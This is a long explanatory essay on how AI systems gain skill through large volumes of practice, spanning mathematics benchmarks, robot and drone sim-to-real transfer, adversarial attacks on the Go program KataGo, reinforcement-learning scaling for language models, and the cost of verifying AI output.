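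AlphaCode finished around the middle of the field in simulated contests against human programmers. On a set of practice problems, increasing the number of programs it generated per problem from a thousand to a million raised the share it solved from about 21% to about 34%.

AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, had a much better verifier. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. As well as making repeated attempts at the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates millions of variations on each one, tries to prove them and learns from its successes before answering the original problem.

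AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. But AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems within the contestants' time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

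### Fixed budgets on open problems

Successes like these are hard to interpret when nobody knows how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to count the failures as well as the successes. Bloom, who runs a website on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 statements that were unsolved in August 2026. He picked them for interest and difficulty, and any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

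GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, counting the failures.

They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups. The first run had solved 2 problems for roughly $20,000 of computing. With the further attempts, the total rose to 5 problems and the cost to over $220,000, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. This comparison is imprecise because some of the extra attempts were on problems Astra had already solved.

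| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra attempted 56 of the other problems two to five times each and failed all 172 attempts. Including the five problems it solved, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance of success, whatever the problem, Astra should have solved about 13 different problems. It solved only five, two of them on every attempt.

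Three failures are weak evidence about any one problem, since a problem with a 20% chance of being solved on each attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time. But 172 failures in a row suggest that the average chance on those 56 problems was below about 2%. A hundred more attempts at each problem might solve a few of them, but more attempts by the same system could be useless on the rest.

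Successful attempts can also use the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. The attempts all came from one model, so they shared its tendencies and weaknesses.

Parallel attempts save time even when every attempt would succeed. The six solutions of problem 74 took about 11 hours on average, and the quickest took 5. Starting all six at once and stopping at the first success would have produced an answer in 5 hours, using 30 hours of machine time.

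Checking proofs in Lean made the experiment possible, because expert mathematicians would have taken much longer to check each claimed proof. But it also made the task harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that it couldn't write out in Lean within its budget.

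Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or AI systems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. So AI could solve at least some of the problems on which Astra kept failing two months earlier. The count doesn't show how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

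### Equal time for people and machines

A fairer comparison gives people and machines the same task and the same number of hours. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, did this with seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster or a small model train better. Each task had an automatic score, so anyone could see at once whether an idea helped. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

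With two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents did well early because they could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but extra hours helped them less. Many of those hours were best spent starting again and keeping the best result, whereas people built on what they had learned in the first few hours.

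OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) found the same pattern when people and machines tried to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. The model o1 led at first, but the human researchers overtook it after about a day. By 48 hours they had scored 41% on a set of three papers, against 27% for o1.

Two contests in 2025 suggest that the point at which people catch up with AI depends on the kind of task as well as the number of hours. At a ten-hour AtCoder final in July, where contestants keep improving an approximate solution to one very hard problem, an OpenAI system came second to a human programmer. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, and the best human team solved 11. The problems in the September contest are separate and have definite answers, so solving quickly helps more and contestants have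 less earlier work to build on.

These results don't settle whether people still gain more than machines from long time budgets, because the systems have improved greatly since. Astra's record on the Erdős problems shows that a machine can now make productive use of several days. One success took 41 hours and another took 84, far beyond the point at which the agents of 2024 had stopped gaining much. The 84-hour run disproved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and which people had not resolved in 95 years of intermittent work.

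But nobody gave mathematicians the same 72 hours, and the choice of problems puts people at a disadvantage. Bloom selected only problems that were still open, which excludes every Erdős problem that people had already solved over the decades. A direct test would give people and machines weeks to work on problems new to both.

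## How well skill learned in simulation carries over

Huge amounts of simulated practice can mislead a learner in two ways. A simulator may differ from the world it imitates, so a skill that works in simulation fails on real equipment. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap. And a system that practises only against itself may never meet the situations a real opponent would create, even if its simulator is perfect.

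### Varying the simulator's physics

The usual remedy for the reality gap is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics at random during training. OpenAI used it to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that learning needed millions of samples, too many for a physical hand, but that the simulator was only a rough copy of the hand. For example, it turned each joint directly, although tendons pull the real fingers, and it treated everything the hand touched as perfectly rigid.

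Their method worked like this:

1. The researchers measured the real hand and set the simulator's values as close to it as they could.
2. At the start of each attempt, the simulator drew new physical values at random and kept them until the attempt ended. The weight of the block and the parts of the hand varied from 50% to 150% of the standard value, friction from 70% to 130%, and the damping of the joints from 30% to 300%.
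3. During the attempt, the simulator added errors to the position readings, delayed the hand's actions and gave the block small random pushes.
4. The network received only readings that the researchers could also supply on the real hand. It had a memory, so it could work out from its first few movements how heavy or slippery the block was.
5. Training adjusted the network to score well on average across all these versions of the world.
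6. The researchers then ran the finished network on the real hand, with no further training.

In symbols, ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ with the highest score in one simulated world, while randomised training looks for those that maximise

average over ξ of score(θ, ξ)

where ξ is the set of physical values for one attempt. The hope is that the real world will seem to the network like one more draw of ξ.

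Randomisation made learning much slower. The network needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn the task with randomisation, compared with about 3 years without it. OpenAI's 384 machines produced about two years of experience an hour, so training took about 50 hours instead of one and a half. But on the real hand, the network trained with randomisation typically turned the block to 13 targets in a row before dropping it, while the network trained without it typically managed none.

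In the formula T = N / R, randomisation raised N about 33-fold, which was practical because R was so high. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a later robot hand that had about 42 years of simulated experience. Its training program widened the random ranges automatically as the hand improved, so the hardest conditions didn't come at the start of training.

Randomisation mainly protects against differences the researchers thought to vary. Andrychowicz and colleagues didn't let their network use the hand's touch sensors, because the sensors' errors depended on things like air pressure and would have been too hard to simulate.

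### Robots that learn to walk

Simple skills don't always need a simulator. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a small four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, entirely in the real world. It made about 400 attempts of up to ten seconds each, which added up to about 53 minutes of movement. More than half of the two hours was spent on other things, presumably including putting the robot back at the start.

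Simulation becomes more useful as robots get harder to control and more expensive to repair after a fall. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20. The skills it learned also worked on the real robot, ANYmal.

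Humanoid robots have more joints to control, and randomisation had pushed their training time back up to several hours. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) cut it to 15 minutes on one gaming graphics card. The simulator still varied the robots' weight, the friction of the ground and the delay before each action took effect. It also shoved the robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest version. The skills carried over to two models of real humanoid robot, one of which also learned a dance lasting more than two minutes from a longer training run on four chips.

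Most of the improvement came from the learning algorithms. The researchers ran variants of SAC and TD3, which both reuse old experience, in thousands of simulated environments at once. In Hamed and colleagues' tests, PPO often learned faster than SAC, but only PPO ran in many environments at once. When Seo and colleagues compared the methods under equal conditions, theirs learned to walk faster than PPO, which struggled with the strongest shoves. Simulating rough ground is slow, so a method that learns more from each simulated step has an advantage.

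Developers usually train a robot, watch it fail unexpectedly, correct the simulator and train it again, often several times. Once each training run takes 15 minutes, they spend most of their time testing the real robot and finding out what went wrong. These robots didn't compete with people, so the results show how quickly machines can learn to walk, but not whether they walk better than people.

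### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing allows a comparison between machines and people. Human pilots steer from a live video feed, and an autonomous drone has to fly the same course using its own sensors and computer.

Swift was the first system to beat champion drone pilots. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich tested it in 2022 and published the results in 2023. Swift trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took about 50 minutes on a desktop computer. The researchers also recorded a few real flights with motion-tracking cameras, measured the simulator's errors, and trained Swift a little more with those errors added to the simulation. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time.

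Swift still relied on the tracking cameras to prepare for the track. In April 2025 a competition in Abu Dhabi banned such help and allowed each drone only one camera and its motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, a drone from Delft University of Technology that reached 100 km/h. During training, the simulator randomised about 30 properties of the drone, most by 40% or 50%. The team trained several versions during the competition, which would have been impossible if a run took weeks.

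The team used little real-world data. To teach the drone to recognise the gates it had to fly through, they gave it 500 real images and 3,500 artificial ones. After a crash or repair, they flew one cautious lap and used the pictures from it to correct the camera's angle.

The simulator predicted the drone's real lap times well but not how often it would crash, because it left out mistakes in the drone's vision. Randomisation made up for many other errors in the simulator. On the fastest run, the drone finished even though the forces on it differed from the simulator's standard values by up to 30%, and sometimes more.

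The drone faced three human world champions in the knockout rounds and won the tournament. It finished the course in 17.18 seconds in the first round and 16.59 seconds in the second, while the fastest time any person recorded in the tournament was 19.71 seconds. Neither of its opponents in those two rounds recorded a finishing time, and in the final neither the drone nor the pilot did. The evidence that the drone was faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was more reliable.

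Even the Delft drone's speed advantage may not apply to other tracks and teams. In a separate comparison in *On Your Own* (2025), the human pilot was faster, at 5.04 seconds to the machine's 5.60. The Delft drone also couldn't detect other drones, and in a race between four autonomous drones it flew into one and came third.

Full-sized racing cars were further behind. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that at the first Abu Dhabi event for autonomous cars, in 2024, the best car was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat. Lap times improved greatly the following season.

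### Table tennis and the errors that opponents find

Small errors in the simulator matter more for a table tennis robot than for a drone flying a race track, because the robot's opponent looks for shots it can't return and can keep playing them.

Google DeepMind built a table tennis robot that played at the level of a human amateur, as The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind's robot serves up impressive ping pong skills in matches*. Sony AI's robot, Ace, has since reached professional level. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) says that the project began in 2020 and that the robot learned its strokes entirely in simulation, then used them on the real table without further training.

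The simulator itself depended on real play. To compute how the ball flies, it uses the equation

mass × acceleration = drag + Magnus force + gravity

Earlier table tennis models calculated drag, which slows the ball, as a fixed coefficient multiplied by the square of the ball's speed. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used data from 277 games to show that the coefficient varies. It is about 0.55 for slow balls but can fall to 0.37 for fast ones with a certain amount of spin. A model that used 0.55 throughout would overestimate the drag on those fast balls by nearly half.

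Ace's developers noticed an error of this kind only after the robot began playing people who hit hard enough to expose it. Their simulator made fast smashes drop too early, so shots that landed on the simulated table flew past the end of the real one.

The largest errors came from the racket's contact with the ball. The rubber doesn't behave the same everywhere, and the raised logo near the handle also affects the bounce. Conti and colleagues added a small neural network to predict what their equations missed. With the standard model, half of the robot's shots landed more than 37 cm from where the simulator predicted. The new model reduced that distance to 15 cm, which they describe as the difference between just returning the ball and being able to aim.

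At around five minutes each, 277 games take only about 23 hours. Gathering the data took far longer, because the robot had to be good enough to draw out professional shots before anyone could record them. Better data improved the simulator, training in the simulator produced a stronger robot, and the stronger robot could get data from stronger players. More computing power speeds up only the simulated part of this cycle.

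In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had trained for more than ten years, and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Sony AI then enlarged the neural network, improved the simulator, fitted stronger motors and added the professionals' shots to the training. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026. Independent umpires attended the matches against four of them.

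| Opponent | World ranking in April 2026 | Best ranking | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyuu Kihara | 26th (women) | 13th | 100% |
| Miu Hirano | 31st (women) | 5th | 100% |
| Igarashi | 223rd (men) | 211th | 50% |
| Ryuzaki | Unranked (men) | 99th | 33% |

Ace had similar success in the matches without independent umpires. It won most or all of its matches against two women, won every match against one man and lost every match against another. These win rates are rough because Ace played only a handful of short matches against each player. They fit Hirano's view that Ace could reach the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because the strongest men have the power and serves to get past it. After about six years of work, Ace can beat some of the world's top players, but it hasn't surpassed the best of them.

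### Driving billions of kilometres in simulation

Driving simulators can produce far more practice than any fleet of cars. Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple reported in 2025 that their system had driven 1.6 billion km in Gigaflow, the simulator that produces 42 years of experience an hour. The system learned entirely by self-play, in which copies of the same network controlled every car, and used no recordings of human driving. The researchers randomised the conditions here too.

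The system achieved the best results so far on three independent driving tests, including one where it drives among recorded human drivers. In a long test with copies of itself, it went 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the distance as more than 3 million km, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. If the cars drove at that speed in training, their 1.6 billion km amounts to about 9,000 years of driving, which Gigaflow could produce in nine days.

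For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km on San Francisco's difficult streets. Gigaflow's figure looks better than either, but it comes from a simulation in which every other driver made decisions the same way the system did, so it may not hold among real drivers, who run red lights, hesitate and wave each other through.

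*SPACeR* (2025) describes one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, which is that cars that learn only from each other may settle on habits that work among themselves but that people find unpredictable. For example, two copies of the same driving system could learn to pass through a narrow gap at speed because each can rely on the other to do exactly the same.

Gigaflow also left out much of what makes real driving hard. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only artificial maps and gave all its vehicles the same handling. Its network received the positions of nearby cars as data, so it didn't have to recognise them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that self-play driving in general had avoided camera images until then, and presents a simulator fast enough to train from them.

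Researchers who want to put a simulation-trained driving system on the roads of Tartu, Estonia, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with different software, but their cars didn't perform as well. They had also changed the training method in several ways, so this doesn't show that Apple's result was wrong, but it does suggest that a fast simulator isn't enough without the right details.

Self-driving car companies still gather much of their evidence by driving on real roads in real time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, took several years to cover the 127 million miles (about 204 million km) it had reported by September 2025 with nobody at the wheel. At the rate above, Gigaflow simulates the same distance in a little over a day.

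Real kilometres test the system in the world where it will be used. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 130 million km of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has a lower death rate than this, a company would have to drive it nearly 400 million km without a death, by the same 3 / p rule that applies to repeated attempts. Simulated kilometres can't replace real ones here, because they would prove the car safe only if the simulator were already known to be accurate about rare accidents. Minor crashes are more common, so a company can compare its rate of those with the rate for human drivers much sooner.

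### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

Go has no reality gap, because a program can follow its rules exactly. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless describes a way to beat it almost every time.

Researchers trained an adversary program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Unlike in self-play, only one side learned, so the adversary could specialise in beating this one opponent. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

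A Go player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo misjudges the danger and doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. The trick worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move, because the search relied on the same mistaken judgement.

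Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. If KataGo's rating were 1,500 points above his, the Elo formula would have given him about one win in 5,600 games. A rating summarizes a player's results against ordinary opponents, so it can't predict results against someone who has found a specific weakness.

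Self-play probably missed the weakness because both sides shared it. A copy of KataGo that can't attack a ring will rarely punish another copy for building one, so the games contain few losses that either could learn from. Running ten times as many games would mostly add more games without such an attack. OpenAI Five's 42 losses to the public may have had a similar cause, though nobody attacked it as systematically.

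### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. The researchers further trained an earlier adversary against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65% of its games. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack too. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built a larger, more elongated ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions a move.

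The repairs cut the attackers' win rate from 97% to 56% and forced them to find new variations. But a program that is superhuman in any useful sense shouldn't lose more than half its games to a specialist that is otherwise poor at Go. The researchers also tried several rounds of attack and repair, and a different type of neural network, but newly trained adversaries beat those versions too.

Another adversary led KataGo to give away two stones, using an attack that did not involve rings. Repairing weaknesses one at a time works only if there are few of them, and nobody knows how many there are. Each repair also has to wait until somebody discovers the next attack.

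### What it takes to say that a machine has surpassed people

The attacks are compatible with KataGo having been superhuman, since it would beat everyone in an ordinary tournament against players who hadn't studied it. Wang and colleagues could play a fixed copy of it as often as they liked, which no human champion would let an opponent do. We also have no reason to think that champions lack weaknesses of their own.

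People do have an important advantage over KataGo, however, because they learn between games. A professional who lost a large ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game, while KataGo can lose the same way until somebody retrains it. Every copy also has the same fault, so an attacker who discovers it can use it against all of them.

Anyone who claims that a machine has surpassed people should therefore say how much its opponents knew about it. A machine can beat every person at a first meeting and still lose to an amateur who has studied it for months. Performance against opponents who have studied the machine matters whenever people have a reason to defeat it, such as when it guards a computer network. It may not matter for a drone that races alone against the clock.

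Nobody has yet tested a table tennis robot against the second standard. All eight professionals were facing Ace for the first time in 2026, and Hirano said the robot was hard to play partly because she couldn't read its intentions. Only Shiomi came back for a second session. She did worse than in her first, but she had only three weeks between the two, and Ace's developers may have improved it in that time. A better test would let the players practise against a fixed version of the robot for several months before the match.

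## How language models practise and where checking slows them

A language model's training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts existing text, and each token is a trial. In reinforcement learning, a trial is an attempt at a whole task, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, and the model gets a score only at the end. One such trial can take thousands or even millions of tokens.

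Pre-training depends on text that people have written. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating this text probably can't take machines beyond people in many important subjects, because it doesn't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. They also think the supply of good text is running out. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect practice that machines generate for themselves to dwarf human data, as it did in Go. But most work has no rules like Go's for determining whether an attempt succeeded.

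### Practising a whole task

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the usual method in detail. In their basic set-up for mathematics problems, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each of 48 problems. An attempt can include about 12,000 tokens of working and 2,000 tokens of solution.
2. A verifier scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
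3. The training program subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts become less probable.
5. The adjusted model attempts the next 48 problems.

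Subtracting the average stops the model from getting credit just because a problem was easy. The program can't identify which steps of a right attempt helped, so it strengthens the pointless ones too. But good steps turn up more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, so over many attempts they gain the most.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned from 5.3 million attempts, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the run took 100,000 chip-hours, so each attempt used an average of about 68 seconds of one chip's time, and 500 chips could finish the run in a little over eight days. A person who finished a problem every 20 minutes, day and night, would need about 200 years to make as many attempts.

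### How much a pass or fail teaches

A score teaches more when it is harder to predict. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

information = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. The last column of the table gives the chance that all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score. When that happens, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from any of them.

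| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

Models also learn little from problems that are too easy. A model that succeeds 99% of the time learns only 0.08 bits per attempt. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model had solved it on at least 90% of attempts, which improved the final model. Self-play avoids this inefficiency because an opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%.

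Longer tasks reduce the number of attempts a model can make in a day. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of a model completes 864 attempts of 10,000 tokens in a day, but fewer than nine attempts of a million tokens. Models also tend to fail more often at longer tasks, because there are more steps to get wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 460-step task 1% of the time.

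The effects of attempt length and success rate multiply. With short attempts and a 50% success rate, a copy of the model gets up to 864 bits of feedback a day. With million-token attempts and a 1% success rate, it gets about 0.7 bits, roughly 1,200 times less. Running enough copies to restore the total would cost roughly 1,200 times as much.

### Why so few bits go so far

The philosopher Toby Ord compared pre-training with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, a model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the right one. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pre-training, because text is fairly predictable. Reinforcement learning provided less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on the reasoning problems of 2024. He guesses that it would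 provide less than 1 bit per million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. He concludes that the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

Yet reinforcement learning has clearly worked. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve hard mathematics problems from 5.3 million scores, which contain at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. To test how little a model has to store to learn this way, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained only an add-on with 3 million parameters. On school and competition mathematics, the add-on learned as much as the full model did when they trained all its parameters.

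*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that answers Ord's argument, argues that reinforcement learning works because a pass or fail is entirely about the task, whereas most of the words a model learns to predict in pre-training have little to do with any particular task. The post points out that reinforcement learning often brings large gains within ten updates, far too few for pre-training to achieve anything, and that models learn less from copying their own successful attempts word for word than from reinforcement learning, even though every copied word provides information.

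The post is self-described speculation and reports no experiments of its own, but its explanation fits the result from Thinking Machines. Ord had also allowed for this possibility, writing that it is nearly always useful to know whether you succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

Both sides agree that the method must start with a strong model. A model that never succeeds gets no useful feedback, and it can't learn a language from scratch from a few million bits. So N can be small in the second stage only because the first stage used trillions of tokens. Developers often add a stage in between, in which the model predicts text that resembles the tasks it will practise, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

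Ord suspects that the missing information limits the breadth of what models learn from reinforcement learning. Pre-training covers everything people write about, so it improved models at thousands of things their developers never thought of. He argues that reinforcement learning can make a model much better than any human at a task it practises, but may do little for other tasks. If so, each new skill needs its own trials. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores is only weak evidence against him, because developers can train on similar puzzles.

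### Returns to more practice

In the game experiments, playing strength rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Khatri and colleagues found a different shape when they measured the share of new mathematics problems that a model solved:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

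With B = 2, close to what the researchers measured for their best method, a model makes half its gain by C_mid and 99% of it by ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase adds less than 1% of the gain. Any pass rate must level off at or below 100%, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method levelled off at about 61%. The curve was regular enough that the researchers could closely predict the second half of a 100,000-chip-hour run from the first half.

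Higher throughput gets a model to its performance ceiling sooner but doesn't raise that ceiling. Other changes did. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its improvement at first but led to a higher final result. A larger model overtook the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In an early version of the method, computing the network's last step more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Tiny rounding differences between the chips that generated the attempts and the chips that trained the model on them had been corrupting the updates.

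Ord is more pessimistic about the returns to reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses published results for OpenAI's models to estimate that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model as much as letting it write 100 times as much when it is in use. In Jones's experiments with Hex, training was a far better substitute for search.

If Ord is right, developers will soon find it too expensive to increase this kind of training further, and models will have to write more for each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Khatri and colleagues' larger model shows how that can happen, because it needed much less practice to reach the same level.

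### Copying, pooling and output speed

During a training run, all the copies of a model learn from each other's attempts. Khatri and colleagues used some chips to generate attempts and others to update the model. As soon as an update was ready, the generating chips switched to the new parameters and continued their half-finished answers. This method reached about the same performance ceiling as waiting for each batch to finish, but used less compute because fewer chips sat idle.

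A language model's skill is stored in a file that its owner can copy. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. People can't pool experience by copying it. A surgeon who has done a thousand operations can pass on only what she can describe or demonstrate, and her trainees still have to practise.

Copies of a model mostly stop pooling what they learn once training ends. Silver and Sutton note that a language model usually carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. A million copies might work on a million new problems in a day and be no better the next day, unless the developer gathers the results, scores them and trains on them. Silver and Sutton want systems that keep learning for months or years, as people do.

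Models also write much faster than people. Commercial services commonly run large models at roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second, depending on the model and the hardware, and chips designed for speed can run some models at over 1,000. The table converts these speeds to words, at three-quarters of a word per token, and compares them with rough figures for people.

| Activity | Words a minute |
|---|---|
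| Person composing text | 20 |
| Person typing | 50 |
| Person reading | 250 |
| Model at 50 tokens a second | 2,250 |
| Model at 100 tokens a second | 4,500 |
| Model at 1,000 tokens a second | 45,000 |

At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 90 times as fast as a person types. Its speed advantage in finishing tasks is smaller, because much of what it writes is intermediate work and it often has to wait for programs to run. METR's estimate that AI agents are several times faster than experts is a better guide to how quickly they finish tasks.

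The model also writes 18 times as fast as a person reads. If people had to check everything, each copy would need 18 people just to read its output, and more to judge whether it was correct.

### Which work has a cheap verifier

In mathematics, a program can do the checking. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then produced about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. It got its practice problems by automatically translating 80 million statements into formal language, according to Nature Asia. Some of the translations were presumably wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove. Translation errors matter much more when someone wants the original question answered.

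Software tests run a program and compare its output with the expected output. They can finish in seconds, but they check only the cases programmers thought to include. A program can pass every test and still be insecure, hard to change or different from what the customer wanted.

| Work | What shows success | Typical wait | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Whether the theorem is the one people meant, or matters |
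| Programming | Tests | Seconds to hours | Faults in untested cases, poor design |
| Legal or medical advice | An expert's opinion | Minutes to days | Good ideas the expert doesn't recognise |
| Running a business | Profit | Months to years | How much was luck |

An expert who took ten minutes to mark each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have needed about 440 years of full-time work, and doubling the number of chips would not have reduced that time.

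Silver and Sutton also object to expert marking because experts usually judge advice before anybody has acted on it. A system that learns from their scores can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton propose to score a system by its results instead. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a Spanish tutor from exam marks.

Measured results are harder to dispute than opinions, but they often take longer to obtain. Heart rate responds to exercise over weeks, and a language exam may be months away. Silver and Sutton also suggest scoring a climate-research system by measured carbon dioxide, which would take years to show an effect. Scoring systems by results, as they propose, would remove the limit that human judgement sets on skill, but in many fields it would also lower throughput. A system could predict the slow results from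 early signs, but its scores would then be only as accurate as the predictions.

### Programmers who wait for reviewers

At software companies, machines help write code faster, but people still do much of the checking. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

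The company reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools and kept rising with experience, doubling after roughly nine months. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more changes than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that the company had to undo or repair did not rise.

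That could mean that the automated reviewers worked well, or that the tests caught most faults anyway. It could also mean that some faults take longer to appear, or that people who skim a change also miss what is wrong with it later. The company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its use, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

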